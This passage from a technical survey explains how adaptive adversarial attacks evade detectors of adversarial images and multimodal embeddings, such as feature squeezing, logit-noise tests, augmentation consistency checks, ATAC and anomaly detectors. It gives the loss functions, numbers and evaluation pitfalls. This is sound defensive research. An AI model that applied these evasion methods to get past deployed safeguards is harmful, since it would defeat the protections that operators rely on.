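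The attacks were tested on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. Three were attacked with both methods, but the steganalysis detector was slow to run, so it was attacked only with orthogonal steps. For the other three, the table gives the better of the two results. An attack counts as successful only if the classifier outputs the target label, which is a wrong label chosen at random, and the detector doesn't flag the image.

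| Detector | Success reported by its designers | Budget 2.6/255, 5% false alarms | Budget 8/255, 5% false alarms | Budget 8/255, 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector is the closest of these to an augmentation check. It compares a classifier's predictions with those of a second classifier that first applies a wavelet transform, which separates coarse detail from fine. At 8/255, the attack evaded the detector 98% of the time, even with a threshold strict enough to flag half of all clean images.

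Neither method is always better. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, selective steps succeeded 83% of the time and orthogonal steps 37%. The steganalysis detector looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels. The result against it is slightly weaker evidence than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues attacked their own version, which replaced the original classifier with a small neural network.

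### Squeezing and combinations of detectors

Feature squeezing was an early target because it combines checks that are supposed to cover each other's weaknesses. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether combining weak defences makes a strong one.

The first attacks targeted each squeezer separately, using correctly classified images from random samples of 100. Median smoothing didn't force the attacker to make larger changes, but reducing the colour depth did. On CIFAR-10, it raised the typical change per colour value from about 1/255 to 4/255, which is still hard to see.

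The attack on the combined detector used gradients from both the original and smoothed versions of the image at once. It left the rounding out of the gradient calculation and checked after each step whether the full detector would accept the image. It restarted the search from different random points and kept the successful image with the smallest change. This crude method worked for every image on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the detector rated the adversarial images as less suspicious on average than the clean originals, with mean scores of 0.168 and 0.225 respectively (higher is more suspicious).

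The typical change for the combined detector on CIFAR-10 was about 3/255, less than the 4/255 for colour reduction alone. The attack on colour reduction must have missed smaller perturbations, because an image that passes the combined detector with a score this low will nearly always fool the classifier after colour reduction too. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the combination is weaker. Figures like these measure what was enough for one particular attack, and a better attack might need less.

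Warren He and colleagues also combined three independently designed detectors, raising an alarm if any one of them did. To evade the combination, an attacker only had to increase the overall size of the perturbation from 0.11 to 0.18, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. The increase was this small partly because the detectors share weaknesses. Images built to evade one detector also evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

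An attacker may not need to know about feature squeezing to get past it. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, evaded it on the same two datasets by using stronger settings of existing attacks. This fits Xu and colleagues' own observation that attacks making larger changes were more likely to get through.

### Measuring the response to noise

By 2020, most designers were testing their defences against attackers who knew about the defences. Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they examined from three leading conferences, though nearly all had passed such a test. Three of the 13 work much like an augmentation check.

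Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add random noise to an image and measure how a classifier's logits change. Logits are the raw scores for each class before the classifier turns them into probabilities. For the predicted class y and any other class i, the detector calculates

Δ = average of [ zᵢ(x + noise) − z_y(x + noise) ] − [ zᵢ(x) − z_y(x) ]

The detector measures how far each class i catches up with the predicted class when noise is added to the image, and flags the image if any class catches up by more than its threshold. Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 99% of standard PGD attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 1% false alarms. They also wrote that an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it.

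Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 6 points on a clean photograph of a cat and by 5 after adding noise. "Dog" has caught up by 1. Standard attacks produce much larger values, for two different reasons:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Attack that makes the smallest possible change | 0.5 | −7 | 7.5 |
| PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 |
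| PGD averaged over noise | 40 | 32 | 8 |

An attack that makes the smallest possible change only just fools the classifier, so noise undoes it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) continues to optimise after the classifier is fooled, so the wrong class's score leads the others by far more than the top class's score does on any clean photograph, and that lead can fall a long way.

Roth and colleagues' own defence-aware test used PGD averaged over noise, as in the last row. The averaging works as it should, making the wrong answer survive the noise, but the loss was wrong because it doesn't stop PGD from making the lead abnormally large.

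Tramèr and colleagues changed the loss. They picked a clean photograph xₜ from another class and used PGD to copy its logits by minimising

‖ z(x′) − z(xₜ) ‖²

The attacked image then has a normal lead. They put the original paper's claimed detection rate at 71.4% in their setting (CIFAR-10 at 8/255). With the new loss, detection fell to 17%, or to 10% for a version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged this loss over noise, detection fell to 0%, and the attack still fooled the classifier every time.

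Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found almost the same attack. They matched the average logits of clean images in the target class, with and without noise. They also trained a small neural network to detect attacks from the same measurements. These are the detection rates on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for one of the four noise levels they tried:

| Detector | False alarms | Standard attack | Attack averaged over noise | Attack that matches clean logits |
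|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 1% | 96.6% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Original test | 5% | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| Trained network | 1% | 99.9% | 74.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained network | 5% | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% |

A detector that flags 5% of clean images but only 2% of attacked ones does worse than random guessing, because it rates the attacked images as more normal than the clean ones. Averaging over noise alone gave much less consistent results. At ten times this noise level, the original test still caught 58.4% of those attacks with a 1% false alarm rate.

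They then retrained the network on images from the matching attack, which raised detection to 62.7% at a 5% false alarm rate. An attack on the retrained network brought detection back down to 1.7%. After many rounds of attacking and retraining, the final detector caught only 2.9%.

The same idea should carry over to encoders. On ImageBind, photographs have an average alignment of only 0.29 with their own labels, so a targeted attack that pushes an image to 0.96 with a sentence gives it an embedding unlike that of any real photograph. An attacker could instead match the image's embedding to that of a real photograph of the target, and match the embedding of each altered copy to that of the photograph altered in the same way. The attacked image's consistency score would then approach that of an ordinary photograph.

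### Adding a test of how easily the image can be attacked

*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (Hu and colleagues, 2019) tries to close this gap with two tests. The noise test flags an image if adding random noise changes the classifier's predictions too much. The step-count test runs an attack on the image and flags it if changing the classifier's answer takes too many steps. Clean photographs pass both tests because they tolerate random noise but are easy to attack. An adversarial image that barely fools the classifier should fail the noise test, and one whose wrong class leads the others by an abnormally large margin should fail the step-count test.

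The designers' own defence-aware attack summed four losses: one to fool the classifier, one to keep predictions stable under noise and two to make the image easy to attack again. Only one of these losses had an adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the loss for fooling the classifier outweighed the rest.

They also noticed that two loss functions that usually perform within a few percentage points of each other had success rates of 8.5% and 32%. The gap arose because the code's version of PGD used the gradient itself, while standard PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so every step has the same size. When a classifier is confident, the gradient of the usual loss can be 0.00001 or smaller, so the attack barely changed the input. The designers said they had intended to leave the sign out. The detector's step-count test also left it out, which probably made the test weaker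 as well.

The successful attack didn't combine any losses. It starts with 100 steps of standard PGD, which produce an adversarial image x′ with a very large lead. It then looks for a suitable blend of this image and the original:

x_α = α x′ + (1 − α) x

If the blend fails the step-count test, its lead is too large, so the program moves towards the original. If it fails the noise test, it is too close to the point where the classifier changes its answer, so the program moves towards x′. Halving the range each time quickly finds a blend that passes both tests, if there is one. If a blend fails both, the program makes a new adversarial image and starts again. An earlier version that tried 1,000 values of α sometimes failed because the right value was below 0.0001.

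This attack stayed within the budgets the designers set and reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet. The detector caught none of the attacked images.

### Comparing a recording with its own beginning

In 2019, Yang and colleagues proposed a similar check for speech recognition that shortens the recording, much as a crop trims an image. The detector transcribes the whole recording, then only the beginning, and compares the second transcript with the start of the first. It counts the letters it would have to insert, delete or replace to make them match. For an ordinary recording of "open the front door", the first half might give "open the", which matches. A standard adversarial recording depends on the whole clip, so cutting it short usually garbles the transcript. A stronger version of the check cuts each recording at a random point between 20% and 80% of its length.

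The detector's designers tried three defence-aware attacks. Tramèr and colleagues thought one of them was almost exactly right, but it sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording. With no limit, an attacker can always succeed, if only by drowning out the original, so the attack must have had a flaw. The designers hadn't released its code, so the flaw remains unknown.

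Tramèr and colleagues wrote their own version, which minimises

L(x′) = L( f(x′), target phrase ) + L( f(beginning of x′), beginning of target phrase )

The attack compared the shortened recording with the final target phrase. Comparing it with the full recording's current transcript would have made the two losses conflict early on, when that transcript was still wrong.

The attack handled random cutting points by targeting the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording at the same time, and it also worked at points in between. Every attacked recording produced the target phrase and evaded the detector. The median size of the largest change rose from 41 to 46, on a scale with 65,536 levels. Random crops may therefore protect an image less than their number suggests, because an attack on a few crops can also work on the rest.

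### Telling a strong test from a weak one

Misleading gradients are behind many of these failures, and they often leave traces in the results. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five warning signs:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- Attackers who can't see the gradients do better than those who can.
- The attack doesn't reach 100% success with an unlimited budget.
- Random search finds adversarial images where the gradient-based attack finds none.
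- A larger budget doesn't lead to more successful attacks.

The speech detector showed the third sign, but passing all five checks doesn't prove a defence is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers for treating the list as conclusive, because some defences with misleading gradients show none of the signs. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning in the results for *The Odds are Odd* either, partly because the paper reported little beyond its detection rates.

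The attack also needs enough steps of the right size. One of the 13 defences combined several different networks, and its designers' attack left it with 48% accuracy. Making the steps three times larger reduced this to 26%. Using 50 steps reduced it to 20%, using 250 steps to 10%, and running the attack three times per image to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, eventually reduced it to 0%. Using many augmentations makes each attack step slower to compute, but that doesn't make a detector a better defence.

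The attacker needs a loss function that matches their goal, so that a better loss always means a more successful attack. In another of the 13 defences, each class had its own detector, and an image had to pass only the detector for its predicted class. The designers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors. An attack that targeted one class at a time cut the defence's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%, with 5% false alarms. AutoAttack, a ready-made tool that Wan and Yang used to test VoteAlign, can't be applied directly to detectors, so a high detection rate against it is no evidence of how well the detector would work against attackers who know about it.

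Finally, a detection rate means little without a fixed false-alarm rate. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at 1% false alarms. In an earlier version of the same paper, they note that real systems would probably need a rate well below 1%, and that many attackers would be happy to succeed much less than half the time. With the thresholds estimated earlier for ImageBind, the detector would flag an attacked image with a consistency score of 0.65 at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% but pass it at 0.01%. An attacked image can therefore pass even when it scores well below the clean average of 0.88.

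A detector's designers have a harder job than its attackers, because one working attack breaks the detector, while a failed attack rules out only that attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner therefore advise designing the attack after the defence is final, and designing a new one whenever the defence changes. The evaluation should count the attacker's best result on each image across all the attacks tried.

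## How much of the gap defence-aware attacks close

Attacked images that survive JPEG compression close about 80% of the gap in consistency scores on ImageBind and about 62% on AudioCLIP. The attack was designed to withstand only one of the detector's six augmentations, so a full defence-aware attack should close more of the gap. Three other experiments help show how much more, although none of them attacks the six-augmentation check directly either.

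### Images that survive compression

Zhang and colleagues first tried JPEG compression as a defence on its own, by compressing every image before encoding it. They used a short version of their attack, with 200 steps instead of 7,500, at a budget of 16/255. Then they added a differentiable approximation of JPEG to the attack and ran it again. The table gives the target alignment and the share of images that received the attacker's label:

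| Image | Alignment, ImageBind | Success, ImageBind | Alignment, AudioCLIP | Success, AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 0.77 | 100% | 0.50 | 100% |
| Standard attack, then compressed | 0.17 | 5% | 0.07 | 27% |
| JPEG-resistant attack | 0.36 | 72% | 0.23 | 98% |
| JPEG-resistant attack, then compressed | 0.40 | 88% | 0.21 | 94% |

Finally, they measured how consistent the JPEG-resistant images were under the detector's six augmentations:

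| Augmentation | Score, ImageBind | Gap closed | Score, AudioCLIP | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.73 | 77% | 0.62 | 64% |
| Mirror image | 0.87 | 82% | 0.71 | 61% |
| Small rotation or shift | 0.74 | 79% | 0.62 | 61% |
| Blur | 0.64 | 81% | 0.56 | 59% |
| Colour jitter | 0.82 | 83% | 0.75 | 65% |
| Change of perspective | 0.87 | 78% | 0.81 | 60% |
| Average | 0.78 | 80% | 0.68 | 62% |

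On ImageBind, the average rose from 0.3725 to 0.7805, compared with 0.8828 for clean images. On AudioCLIP, it rose from 0.3284 to 0.6779, compared with 0.8937.

The attack closed about the same share of the gap for every augmentation, which is odd because it was built to withstand only JPEG compression. A perturbation that survives compression may rely on coarser patterns, which would also survive blurring. But this can't explain the result for mirroring, which removes no detail.

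A simpler explanation is that the JPEG-resistant attack moves the embedding a shorter distance. On ImageBind, an attacked image has a target alignment of 0.36 and its compressed copy has 0.40. If the two embeddings had only the target direction in common, their similarity would be about 0.36 × 0.40, or 0.14. Their similarity is 0.73, so they must have a lot more in common, presumably including much of the original photograph's meaning.

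Separating the two explanations would require stopping the standard attack when it first reaches an alignment of 0.36 and measuring the consistency score there. If that score were also near 0.78, the resistance to JPEG would have contributed nothing. Either way, 72% of the JPEG-resistant images still got the attacker's label without compression, so the attack doesn't look clean merely because it failed.

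### What a threshold would still catch

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack defeats the detector, because the scores of the JPEG-resistant images overlap with those of clean ones. But two sets of scores can overlap and still differ enough for a detector to be useful. We can estimate how useful with the same normal approximation as before. At 5% false alarms, the threshold is about 0.768 on ImageBind and 0.795 on AudioCLIP. The JPEG-resistant scores have deviations of 0.09 and 0.11, which gives

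ImageBind: (0.768 − 0.7805) / 0.09 ≈ −0.14, so the detector flags about 44%

AudioCLIP: (0.795 − 0.6779) / 0.11 ≈ 1.06, so the detector flags about 86%

Stricter limits on false alarms reduce both figures:

| False-alarm rate | Flagged, ImageBind | Flagged, AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 86% |
| 1% | 25% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 61% |

The corresponding AUCs are about 0.82 and 0.96, down from more than 0.99 for the standard attack.

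These estimates may be too low. The deviations in the paper's row of averages are close to the average of the six separate deviations, but averaging six scores for each image gives a less variable result unless the scores are perfectly correlated. At 5% false alarms, the detector would flag about 62% of the ImageBind attacks if the scores had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, and about 92% if they were independent. Independence is unlikely, because an image that is stable under blur is probably also more stable than average under rotation, but 44% still looks like the low end of the range.

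On this evidence, "defeated" is therefore too strong a word for AudioCLIP, though it's closer to the truth for ImageBind. If 1 input in 10,000 were adversarial, a detector that caught 44% of attacks would raise about 1,100 false alarms for each attack it caught, compared with about 500 under the standard attack.

The attacker also has to fool the encoder and pass the check with the same image. On ImageBind, 72% of the images fool the encoder and about 56% pass the check, so between 28% and 56% do both, depending on the overlap. The true share is probably in the lower half of that range, because the images that fail to fool the encoder are likely the ones whose embeddings moved least, which would make them more likely to pass the check.

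### Paying in target alignment

On ImageBind, making the attack resistant to JPEG compression lowered its alignment with the target from 0.77 to 0.36. That is still higher than the 0.29 alignment between ordinary photographs and their own labels, and an attack fools the classifier whenever the attacker's label scores higher than the others. Zhang and colleagues' query-based attack on ImageBind succeeded 98% of the time with an average alignment of only 0.26.

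An image generator needs higher alignment with the target. With those same images, its output matched the attacker's target 0% of the time. When the researchers let the attack continue to an alignment of 0.37, this rose to 38%. The standard attack with full access reached 64%. Sawai and Zhou found a similar pattern on ImageBind with an attack that only increases target alignment. They counted a generated picture as a success if the target was among a classifier's ten best guesses out of 1,000. The success rate was 24% at an alignment of 0.3, 57% at 0.4 and 81% at 0.7.

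So an attacker who wants a wrong label may lose little by accepting a lower alignment, while one who wants a particular picture loses much more.

### Attacks tailored to ATAC

Su and Balogh attacked their own defence in two ways, with full knowledge of its augmentations and settings. ATAC computes how well the drifts of five altered copies agree, and corrects the embedding if the agreement score exceeds 0.85. One attack, called Lure, sets off the correction and tries to make the corrected embedding wrong. The other, called Avoid, tries to fool CLIP while keeping the agreement score low enough to prevent a correction. Both attacks maximise a sum of two terms:

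Lure: loss of the corrected embedding + agreement score

Avoid: loss of the uncorrected embedding − agreement score

Here the loss is high when CLIP considers the correct label unlikely.

ATAC's correction switches on abruptly at the threshold, which leaves no useful gradient. Su and Balogh therefore replaced the switch with a steep ramp during the attack. The ramp applies 12% of the correction at an agreement score of 0.80 and 88% at 0.90.

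These are ATAC's accuracies on six datasets at a budget of 4/255:

| Dataset | Clean images | Standard attack | Lure | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 52.7% | 86.3% | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| Caltech256 | 79.1% | 90.9% | 15.8% | 47.5% |
| Oxford Pets | 85.2% | 87.5% | 10.8% | 45.8% |
| Stanford Cars | 51.4% | 70.8% | 4.2% | 18.3% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 37.3% | 66.6% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| DTD (textures) | 38.5% | 76.1% | 3.3% | 15.4% |

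The paper gives averages of 76.7% for the standard attack, 7.2% for Lure and 24.3% for Avoid, but the rows average 79.7%, 7.7% and 24.6%. The printed averages seem to contain small errors, which don't affect the comparison. All the Lure and Avoid figures are multiples of 1/240, which suggests that each comes from about 240 images.

Accuracy on clean images is a better baseline than accuracy under the standard attack, which is misleading because the direction of that attack's push reveals the correct label. ATAC averages 57.3% on clean images from these datasets, and it keeps about 42% of that accuracy under Avoid and about 13% under Lure.

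Lure may work so well because ATAC's correction is seven times the mean drift. An attacker who can change the drift slightly can therefore change the final embedding a lot. Su and Balogh suggest instead that Lure finds perturbations that the augmentations don't undo as easily, and both explanations could be true.

The reason Avoid does worse is less obvious, because an attacker who prevents the correction faces only ordinary CLIP, which standard PGD fools almost every time. Su and Balogh argue that the two parts of the attack conflict. Raising the loss pushes the image's embedding away from the correct label, but the embeddings of the altered copies move less. Their drifts then point the same way, which raises the agreement score. In the rough geometric model used earlier, a strong push moves the original too far from the centre of its copies for the score to stay below 0.85.

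The weighting of the two terms probably made this worse. At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, a change of 0.01 in one similarity shifts a class score by 1, while the agreement score can hardly change by more than 1 at all. With equal weights, the first term dominates and keeps growing after CLIP has already given a wrong answer, which is the "perturbation waste" that Bryniarski and colleagues describe.

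A better version of Avoid could stop raising the loss once CLIP's answer is wrong, or attack the altered copies as well as the original. If the copies moved with the original, the drifts would shrink and the conflict would mostly disappear. Su and Balogh ran only ten steps with one fixed weight, so 24.3% is an upper limit on how well ATAC resists avoidance, and the true figure is probably well below it.

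They also count the attacker's computing time in ATAC's favour. Attacking ATAC took about 0.65 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 to 0.15 seconds for test-time counterattacks, the rival defence of Xing and colleagues. But an attacker can still prepare 1,000 images against ATAC in about 11 minutes.

Only Avoid is relevant to a detector, because Lure is designed to trigger detection. Even the result for Avoid is an accuracy, not a detection rate, because it counts both images that never fooled CLIP and images that triggered the correction and were then classified correctly.

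### Hiding among clean embeddings

*Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, by a different group (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), studies detectors that check whether an embedding lies where clean embeddings usually lie. Standard attacks do badly against these detectors because the adversarial images have embeddings so unlike those of real photographs.

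Their Proxy Targeted Attack pulls the embedding towards two groups of examples at once. For a target such as "elephant", the attacker collects several texts that mention elephants and several clean photographs of elephants. The program then minimises

L = 1 − (average cosine similarity to the texts) + λ · (average distance to the photographs)

A higher λ hides the image better but makes it match the texts less well. Using several texts also helps when the attacker doesn't know the exact wording of a search, because an image optimised for "a photo of an elephant" can rank first for that phrase but much lower for "a walking elephant".

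Zhifang Zhang and colleagues ranked attacked images among 100 clean ones by how anomalous four detectors rated them. A rank of 1% means that the detector rated the attacked image the most anomalous.

| What the detector measures | Standard attack | Proxy attack, classification | Proxy attack, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest clean embeddings | 1% | 36% | 9% |
| Density of the surrounding region | 1% | 22% | 9% |
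| Ease of isolation by random splits | 1% | 71% | 3% |
| Distance from the main directions of variation | 1% | 29% | 6% |

For classification, the proxy images are hard to distinguish from clean images. For retrieval, the average proxy image still ranks in the most suspicious tenth, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag it in one of the four cases.

On three encoders at a budget of 8/255, the standard attack succeeded in 93.2% of classification attempts without a detector, but only 20.0% of attempts both succeeded and evaded detection. The corresponding rates for the proxy attack were 98.3% and 84.2%. In retrieval, requiring the attack to evade detection as well lowered the standard attack's success rate from 46.5% to 14.8% and the proxy attack's from 77.7% to 61.8%. The proxy attack's extra term adds almost no computing time because the attacker computes the example embeddings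 in advance. On ImageBind, it raised the time per step from 121.1 to 121.3 milliseconds.

The paper also includes a theorem about the trade-off between matching the target and staying close to clean data. Let v be the attacked embedding, and suppose that its average squared distance to clean photographs of the target may be at most β. Let Δ be the vector from the centre of the photograph embeddings to the centre of the text embeddings, and let σ_S and σ_T measure how spread out the photographs and the texts are. The smallest average squared distance to the texts that the attacker can reach is then

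( max{ ‖Δ‖ − √(β − σ_S), 0 } )² + σ_T

The proof uses the fact that the average squared distance from a point to a set of points equals the squared distance to the set's centre plus the set's spread. The limit β therefore confines v to a ball of radius √(β − σ_S) around the centre of the photographs. The attacker's best choice is the point in that ball closest to the centre of the texts.

Suppose the two centres are 1 apart and both spreads are 0.3. With β = 0.55, the radius is 0.5 and the best distance is 0.5² + 0.3 = 0.55. If the defender tightens β to 0.34, the radius shrinks to 0.2 and the best distance rises to 0.8² + 0.3 = 0.94.

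The trade-off gives defenders only limited protection. Even with the tightest possible limit, v can lie at the centre of the elephant photographs, where a good encoder will recognise an elephant. The attack can therefore still work, although the attacker can't match the text much better than real photographs do.

The theorem also lets v be any vector, whereas a real attacker has to reach v by changing pixels within the budget. Zhifang Zhang and colleagues say the theorem doesn't give an exact guarantee for every detector. Its link to the nearest-neighbour detector and the one based on the main directions of variation is direct. The link is looser for the density detector, and only an intuition for random splits.

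They did not test augmentation consistency, and neither the theorem nor the ranks can replace that test, because both concern the position of one embedding, while a consistency check measures how far the embedding moves when the image is augmented. For example, the embedding of an altered monkey photograph could lie in the middle of the elephant embeddings, and mirroring the photograph could move it back among the monkey embeddings.

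Zhifang Zhang and colleagues' closest experiment used blur, JPEG compression and small geometric changes as preprocessing, with an attack that optimised through approximations of all three. On one dataset, with the LanguageBind encoder, the attack put the image first in the search results 97% of the time without preprocessing, 89% after blur, 63% after the geometric changes and 52% after compression. So a proxy attack can make altered copies match the target too. But they didn't compare the embeddings before and after each change, so we can't work out the consistency scores from these figures.

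### GapAttack

Sawai and Zhou provide some evidence that an ordinary position is not enough. CLIP-style encoders put photographs and texts in separate regions of the embedding space, even when they mean the same thing. An attack that only increases target alignment drags the image towards the text region. GapAttack counters this by adding a term for the position along the line between the two regions. If ĝ is the direction from the average image embedding to the average text embedding, z the attacked embedding and t the target text, GapAttack maximises

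z · t + λ (t − z) · ĝ

The second term rewards embeddings that stay on the image side. Suppose the target text is at 1 along this line, and two attacked embeddings have the same target alignment of 0.5, but the first is at 0.8 along the line and the second is at 0.1. With λ = 0.4, the first scores 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.58 and the second scores 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.86, so the attack selects the second.

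Sawai and Zhou chose λ so that attacked and clean images had the same average position along the line at an alignment of 0.5. For ImageBind, they drew the line from the images to the midpoint of the text and sound averages, and λ was 0.4. They aimed to mislead captioning and image generation more often. At an alignment of 0.7, the success rate on ImageBind rose from 45% to 56% for captions and from 81% to 90% for generated images.

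They also measured GapAttack's consistency under the same six augmentations as the alignment-only attack described earlier, although GapAttack doesn't optimise against any of them. At an alignment of 0.7, it scored 0.38 on average, compared with 0.32 for the alignment-only attack and 0.91 for clean images. GapAttack therefore closed about 10% of the gap:

| Augmentation | Alignment only | GapAttack | Gap closed |
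|---|---|---|---|
| Change of perspective | 0.21 | 0.31 | 16% |
| Blur | 0.19 | 0.30 | 15% |
| Rotation, with a slight shift, shrink and shear | 0.23 | 0.32 | 13% |
| Mirror image | 0.40 | 0.44 | 7% |
| Colour jitter | 0.38 | 0.41 | 6% |
| JPEG compression | 0.49 | 0.50 | 2% |

A score of 0.38 is so far below the clean average that any sensible threshold should catch nearly all of these images. This result shows that an attack can move its images to a position more typical of clean images and still leave them almost as unstable as before. We can't infer the proxy attack's score from it, because GapAttack matches the position of clean images along only one direction in a 1,024-dimensional space.

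The JPEG-resistant images closed 80% of the gap with an alignment of only 0.36, while GapAttack closed 10% and kept an alignment of 0.7. Adapting to an augmentation may be much more effective than adjusting the embedding's position, or low alignment may account for most of the difference. The two experiments also used different images, budgets and augmentation settings, so they can't show which explanation is right.

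### The missing test

None of these four experiments attacks the whole consistency check. To test it directly, an attacker would optimise target alignment on the original image and all six altered copies at once, which is expectation over transformation applied to the detector's list of alterations. A second version could match each copy to a clean photograph of the target altered in the same way.

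The test should measure how many images both fool the encoder and pass the check, at several false-alarm rates and budgets. It should also include a standard attack stopped at the same target alignment, to separate the benefit of adaptation from the effect of a weaker attack.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a similar test for a detector that compares the outputs of different models instead of altered copies. The attack includes a loss, weighted by β, that encourages the outputs to agree. As β rises, the consistency scores of attacked images move towards those of clean images and the AUC falls, but it is still 0.95 at β = 0.995. The paper concludes that the detector is effective against this attack. This test provides better evidence than one against attackers unaware of the detector, but a fixed weight is a poor way to balance two goals. The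 high AUC is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the attacked images still fool the models at each weight.

Many designers still test their defences only against attackers who ignore them. Malik and colleagues, for example, ran PGD against plain CLIP and then applied their drift-based detector to the resulting images. They argue that this is realistic because attackers can download the public model but don't know which defence is used with it.

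An attacker may adapt to augmentations without knowing about any detector. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* describes an attack that optimises one perturbation through random transformations so that it also works on models the attacker can't access. Without the transformations, its success rate on four ImageNet classifiers fell by between 57 and 75 percentage points. Attackers who want their images to work on unfamiliar models therefore have a reason to make them stable under augmentation, and such images might also pass a consistency check the attackers didn't know about.

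Computing time is not much of an obstacle to the direct test. With six augmentations, running 1,000 steps on each of 100 images would take 700,000 passes through the encoder, compared with 750,000 for the 7,500-step attack that Tingwei Zhang and colleagues ran on each set of 100 images.

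## Why no consistency check is safe in general

The consistency score measures whether an image's embedding stays nearly the same when the image changes slightly, not whether the embedding is correct. If a broken encoder gives every image the same embedding, every image scores a perfect 1 even though the embeddings are useless. Working encoders also make mistakes that persist when the image changes. If an encoder embeds a clear photograph of a husky as a wolf, it will probably do the same with mirrored and blurred copies, and the photograph will pass the check.

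To evade a consistency check, an attacker needs an image that the model misclassifies in the same way under every augmentation. Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of a monkey to be classified as an elephant. Suitable embeddings exist, because any real photograph of an elephant and its augmentations have them. But the attacker may not be able to get close to them by changing the monkey photograph within the perturbation budget.

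Standard attacks fail the check because their loss has no term for stability under augmentation. Carlini and Wagner concluded from the ten detectors they studied that properties believed to be intrinsic to adversarial inputs are not, and instability under augmentation may well be another such property. It varies with the attack's goal, since GapAttack's images were more stable than the alignment-only attack's at every target alignment where Sawai and Zhou compared the two.

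### A two-pixel encoder

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder turns it into a single number:

f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂

The detector has one augmentation, which swaps the two pixels. In every clean image the pixels are equal, so the swap changes nothing and the two outputs match exactly.

An attacker wants to raise the output by 1 with the smallest possible change, measured by straight-line distance. That change is (0.3, 0.1), which is largest where the encoder's weight is largest and raises the output by 3 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. After the swap, the change becomes (0.1, 0.3), which raises the output by 3 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The two outputs now differ by 0.4, so the detector raises an alarm.

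The change (0.25, 0.25) raises the output by 1 both before and after the swap. The outputs match, so no threshold can separate this image from a clean one. The first change, (0.3, 0.1), has a length of √(0.3² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.316, and the second has a length of √(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.354, so evading the detector takes a 12% longer change. If the limit is on each pixel instead of on the total length, (0.25, 0.25) is already the smallest change that raises the output by 1.

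A real detector also has to allow some difference, because clean images don't score exactly 1. If this one accepts differences of up to 0.2, the change (0.275, 0.175) is enough, and it is only 3% longer than the standard attack.

The extra cost depends on how similarly the encoder responds to the original and the copy. Here the weights are (3, 1) for the original and (1, 3) for the copy, and their cosine similarity c is 0.6. When both sets of weights have the same length, the shortest change that moves both outputs equally is longer than the standard attack by a factor of

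√[ 2 / (1 + c) ]

The factor is 1.12 for c = 0.6. An encoder with f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ has c = −0.6 and a factor of 2.24. The attack is impossible only when c = −1, as with f(x) = x₁ − x₂, but that encoder is useless because it outputs 0 for every clean image.

The example is unrealistic in that the change (0.25, 0.25) turns one clean image into another, which no detector could flag. Adding a third pixel fixes this. If the third pixel equals the other two in clean images, the encoder ignores it, and the swap leaves it in place, then the change (0.25, 0.25, 0) still passes the check, but the resulting image is no longer clean.

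### Counting the conditions

An attacker has to set 7 × 1,024 = 7,168 numbers to control the ImageBind embeddings of an image and its six augmented copies. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values the attacker can adjust, or 21 for each of those numbers. If the encoder were linear and the 7,168 conditions didn't contradict one another, the solutions would form a space of 143,360 dimensions. The detector would need 146 augmentations to impose as many conditions as there are pixel values.

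Most attackers don't need that much control, because they only care about each version's alignment with the target, which leaves seven conditions. If the seven gradients have equal lengths and unrelated directions, moving all seven alignments takes a change √7, or about 2.6, times as long as moving one. About the same factor applies to a limit on each colour value if the weights follow a bell curve. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 would then have the equivalent of about 6/255 for each version. The standard attack of Zhang and colleagues reached an average alignment of 0.57 on the unaltered image with a budget of only 1/255.

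This shows that a solution can exist under a linear approximation, but it doesn't prove that one fits the budget. Encoders are not linear, and a first-order estimate can be badly wrong for large changes. Some augmentations may also have gradients that oppose each other, like the weights of the encoder with c = −0.6, which makes the attack harder.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

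The counting argument covers one kind of detector, but Tramèr proved a result for all detectors attached to classifiers. Any such detector that is robust at distance ε can be used to build a classifier that is robust at ε/2, with an error rate under attack that is no higher.

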